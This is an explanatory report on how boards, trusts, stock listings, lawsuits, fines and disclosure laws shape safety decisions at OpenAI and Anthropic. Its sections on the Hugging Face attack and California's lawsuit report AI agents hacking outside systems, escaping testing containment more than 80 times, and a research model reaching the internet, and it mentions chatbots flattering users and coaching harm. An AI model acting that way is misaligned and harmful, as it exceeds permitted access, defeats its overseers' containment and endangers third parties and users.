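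Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competing lab, later sued the company over its change from a nonprofit into a business. A jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). At the trial, former director Tasha McCauley testified that the board "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed" (Courthouse News, *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*).

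Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once incorrectly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony doesn't establish that money or a rival was the reason for the attempt to bypass the review.

The present committee may also know too little. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff made several decisions that the committee might have wanted to question. On 27 June 2026 they linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.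 Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about any of this. Its authority covers development as well as releases, so it could have demanded better monitoring if it had known.

Most of the directors also have divided duties. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners. The agreement with California required OpenAI to add one more independent director besides Kolter within a year. In September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher.

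Christiano also joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. This belief gives him a strong reason to ask for a delay when test results are unclear, although he is only one member.

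The attorneys general can enforce the agreement if the directors ignore it. Senior managers have to meet California's office at least quarterly, and the foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would sue if she had to (Delaware Public Media, 2025). But officials who meet a company quarterly will find it hard to intervene in a launch that takes a few weeks to prepare.

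### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have no special rule for safety decisions. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. They can therefore delay a model at shareholders' expense, or decide that the commercial benefits of launching it outweigh a modest risk. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

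The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei directly. They would have to replace enough directors and rely on the new ones to act, which would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week.

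The trust may also get little warning of a model launch. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the trust's 2023 terms entitle it to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. It's uncertain whether a launch would count. But Anthropic's current safety policy requires the trust's approval to go ahead with a high-risk model if the decision rests largely on a comparison with rivals. This gives the trust a direct say when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

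On most other matters, Anthropic's seven founders have the final word. They hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote, any four can decide how the share is used and so outvote all public shareholders combined. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi, who describes it as a good governance body but not a safety body. In a serious dispute, people who own Anthropic shares could therefore defeat the trustees, who have no money at stake.

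The founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, or about $21 billion per founder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged to give 80% of this to charity. The pledge weakens their personal incentive to maximize the share price, but a 10% fall would still cost each of them roughly $400 million of the part they plan to keep.

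Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic has paused training and restricted a release, but it has not publicly credited the committee or the trust with either decision. There is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's leaders can hold back a model than that anyone could make them do so.

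Google and Meta have no foundation or trust above their boards. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares also protect him from other investors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Shareholders raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, but the company resisted, and they didn't have the votes to make it change course. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

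### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026, above its planned range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company was then worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares promised to employees and others, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). One day's trading is very weak evidence of what investors think of Anthropic's approach to safety.

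A listed company has to publish its results every quarter. If a listed lab postponed a model worth $1 billion a month from 1 June to 1 July, its second-quarter revenue would fall by $1 billion, equal to about 6% of what Anthropic earned in its latest quarter. The delay might hardly matter over several years, but analysts would notice it within weeks. Managers therefore have a new reason to launch before a quarter ends.

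Public shareholders together have only 49.9% of the votes, so they can't remove Anthropic's leaders for missing a forecast. But the share price matters to employees who own stock and to Anthropic itself, which has $900.9 billion of commitments and may need to raise more money. If the price fell by a third, Anthropic would have to issue 50% more shares to raise the same amount.

A listing also forces a company to disclose information it might prefer to keep private. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's finances, largest customers and compute contracts comes from its prospectus. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) points out that a private company doesn't have to report constantly to shareholders. The public finds out what OpenAI's investors learn about its revenue targets mostly through leaks.

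Shareholders of a listed company can sue if it misled them about a serious problem. This gives Anthropic's executives a reason to disclose accidents promptly and to warn about every conceivable danger in advance. Investors will have a weaker case after an accident if the company told them it might happen. The risks fill 93 pages, nearly a third of Anthropic's prospectus. They include the possibility that new models will arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News. Such a warning helps protect Anthropic in court but doesn't oblige it to slow down.

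### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and said the listing might take a while, because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In August, Friar told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or possibly sooner if business improved.

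Altman gave a different reason in September, when he told Fortune in an interview that he ruled out a 2026 IPO because OpenAI had work to do on safety and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) quotes him saying it was unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade". Two weeks later he said the company would not hurry to list until it could "make confident safety decisions".

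He may well have meant this, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. But a delay to 2027 was already likely for financial reasons, and OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so it didn't immediately need money from the stock market. The postponement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI gave up money for safety.

As a private company, OpenAI doesn't have to publish quarterly results, but it still faces the pressure that comes with a listing. A company that expects to sell shares in 2027 wants its revenue to look good in the quarters just before. Brockman told staff to put revenue first when OpenAI was preparing to go public and had fallen behind its internal target.

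### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law is something that harms a community or many people. He did not base the case on the restructuring agreement.

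CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as saying the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is a court opponent's allegation of commercial pressure, and to support it, the state would need records of managers choosing speed over a precaution. Lawsuits can uncover such records because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

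The complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. The state also describes the 20 September incident, in which a research model got onto the internet after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before people intervened.

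OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address such behavior, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found. He has a point, because Anthropic's and Meta's models have also entered other organizations' systems without permission. But OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious, and the company may still have failed to take reasonable precautions even though other labs have the same problem. No court has ruled on the claims.

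Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The demand for profits may be hard to apply to a company that loses money, although a court could try to calculate what OpenAI saved by skipping safeguards. An order to change how OpenAI tests would matter more, because if a judge required better containment before further testing, the company might have to delay models whatever its revenue target.

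Other governments are suing OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight other states allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving the model. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. Reporting dangerous users takes staff and rules about when to override their privacy, so this case could make OpenAI spend more on supervising a product most people use for free.

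### Fines, settlements and insurance

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. OpenAI earns about $4.2 billion a month at its $50 billion run rate, so the effect of the fines depends mostly on how a court counts violations. The table assumes that both named defendants pay for each one, and adds Meta's settlement for comparison:

| What the company pays for | Total | Equivalent in OpenAI's revenue |
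|---|---|---|
| 80 incidents, with one violation each | $400,000 | About 4 minutes |
| Each of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators traced in the Hugging Face attack | $88 million | About 15 hours |
| One million people misled by statements about safety, with one violation each | $5 billion | About 36 days |
| Meta's settlement over children's safety, at its maximum | $18 billion | About 4 months |

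Anthropic earns even more, about $5.7 billion a month, so an $18 billion settlement would cost it a little over three months of revenue. Neither company would go bankrupt over that amount today. But it is more than OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025, and an investor considering OpenAI's next funding round would probably take it into account.

A company deciding whether to skip a test would also consider how likely it is to be caught. Suppose skipping a month of testing gains a lab $1 billion and raises its chance of paying a penalty by 5 percentage points. The penalty would have to be more than $20 billion to make the shortcut unprofitable. Even Meta's settlement would fall slightly short of that. It also came after years of complaints, when the executives who made the original decisions might have left.

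Insurance could in principle make a lab pay for weak safeguards before an accident happens. An insurer that had to cover accidents would want to inspect the lab's safeguards and could charge a higher annual premium if they were poor, so a manager who wanted to cut a test would face a higher premium. However, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI accident may exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, can cover.

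If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage, the average cost would be $200 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford. But the insurer would need access to $200 billion in case the accident happened in the first year. It also couldn't spread the risk as it does with house fires, because one fault in a model could affect thousands of customers at once. And insurers have no long record of AI accidents to show whether the true chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. So a lab is least likely to pay a realistic premium for the accidents that matter most for safety.

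### Disclosure laws and federal inquiries

Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, the state can penalize a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. This makes a voluntary promise partly enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework.

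The older framework involves outside parties in evaluations, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also leaves out the older one's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches the critical level in certain areas. It mostly covers models offered to outsiders, whereas the older one applies to models used inside the company. If that reading is right, a company under pressure to launch could drop some of its stricter promises without risking a penalty under the California law. The new framework would also have contained little that applied to the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

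After the attack, OpenAI asked for a stricter law, writing to California's governor in support of shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Such requirements would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage if competitors had to meet them too, so it could have written the letter out of concern about safety, self-interest or both.

Officials are also demanding information. A coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI to explain the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards. These inquiries don't stop a release by themselves, but they may give regulators their first detailed view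 of how the companies weighed launch dates against safeguards, if managers wrote their reasons down.

The American government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, a frontier model, by imposing export restrictions within three weeks of its launch. The government didn't have to prove any harm in court. But export controls protect national security, so they would do little to stop a chatbot that flatters vulnerable people. Those cases fall to the states and the Federal Trade Commission, which usually act only after a product has been on sale for months or years.
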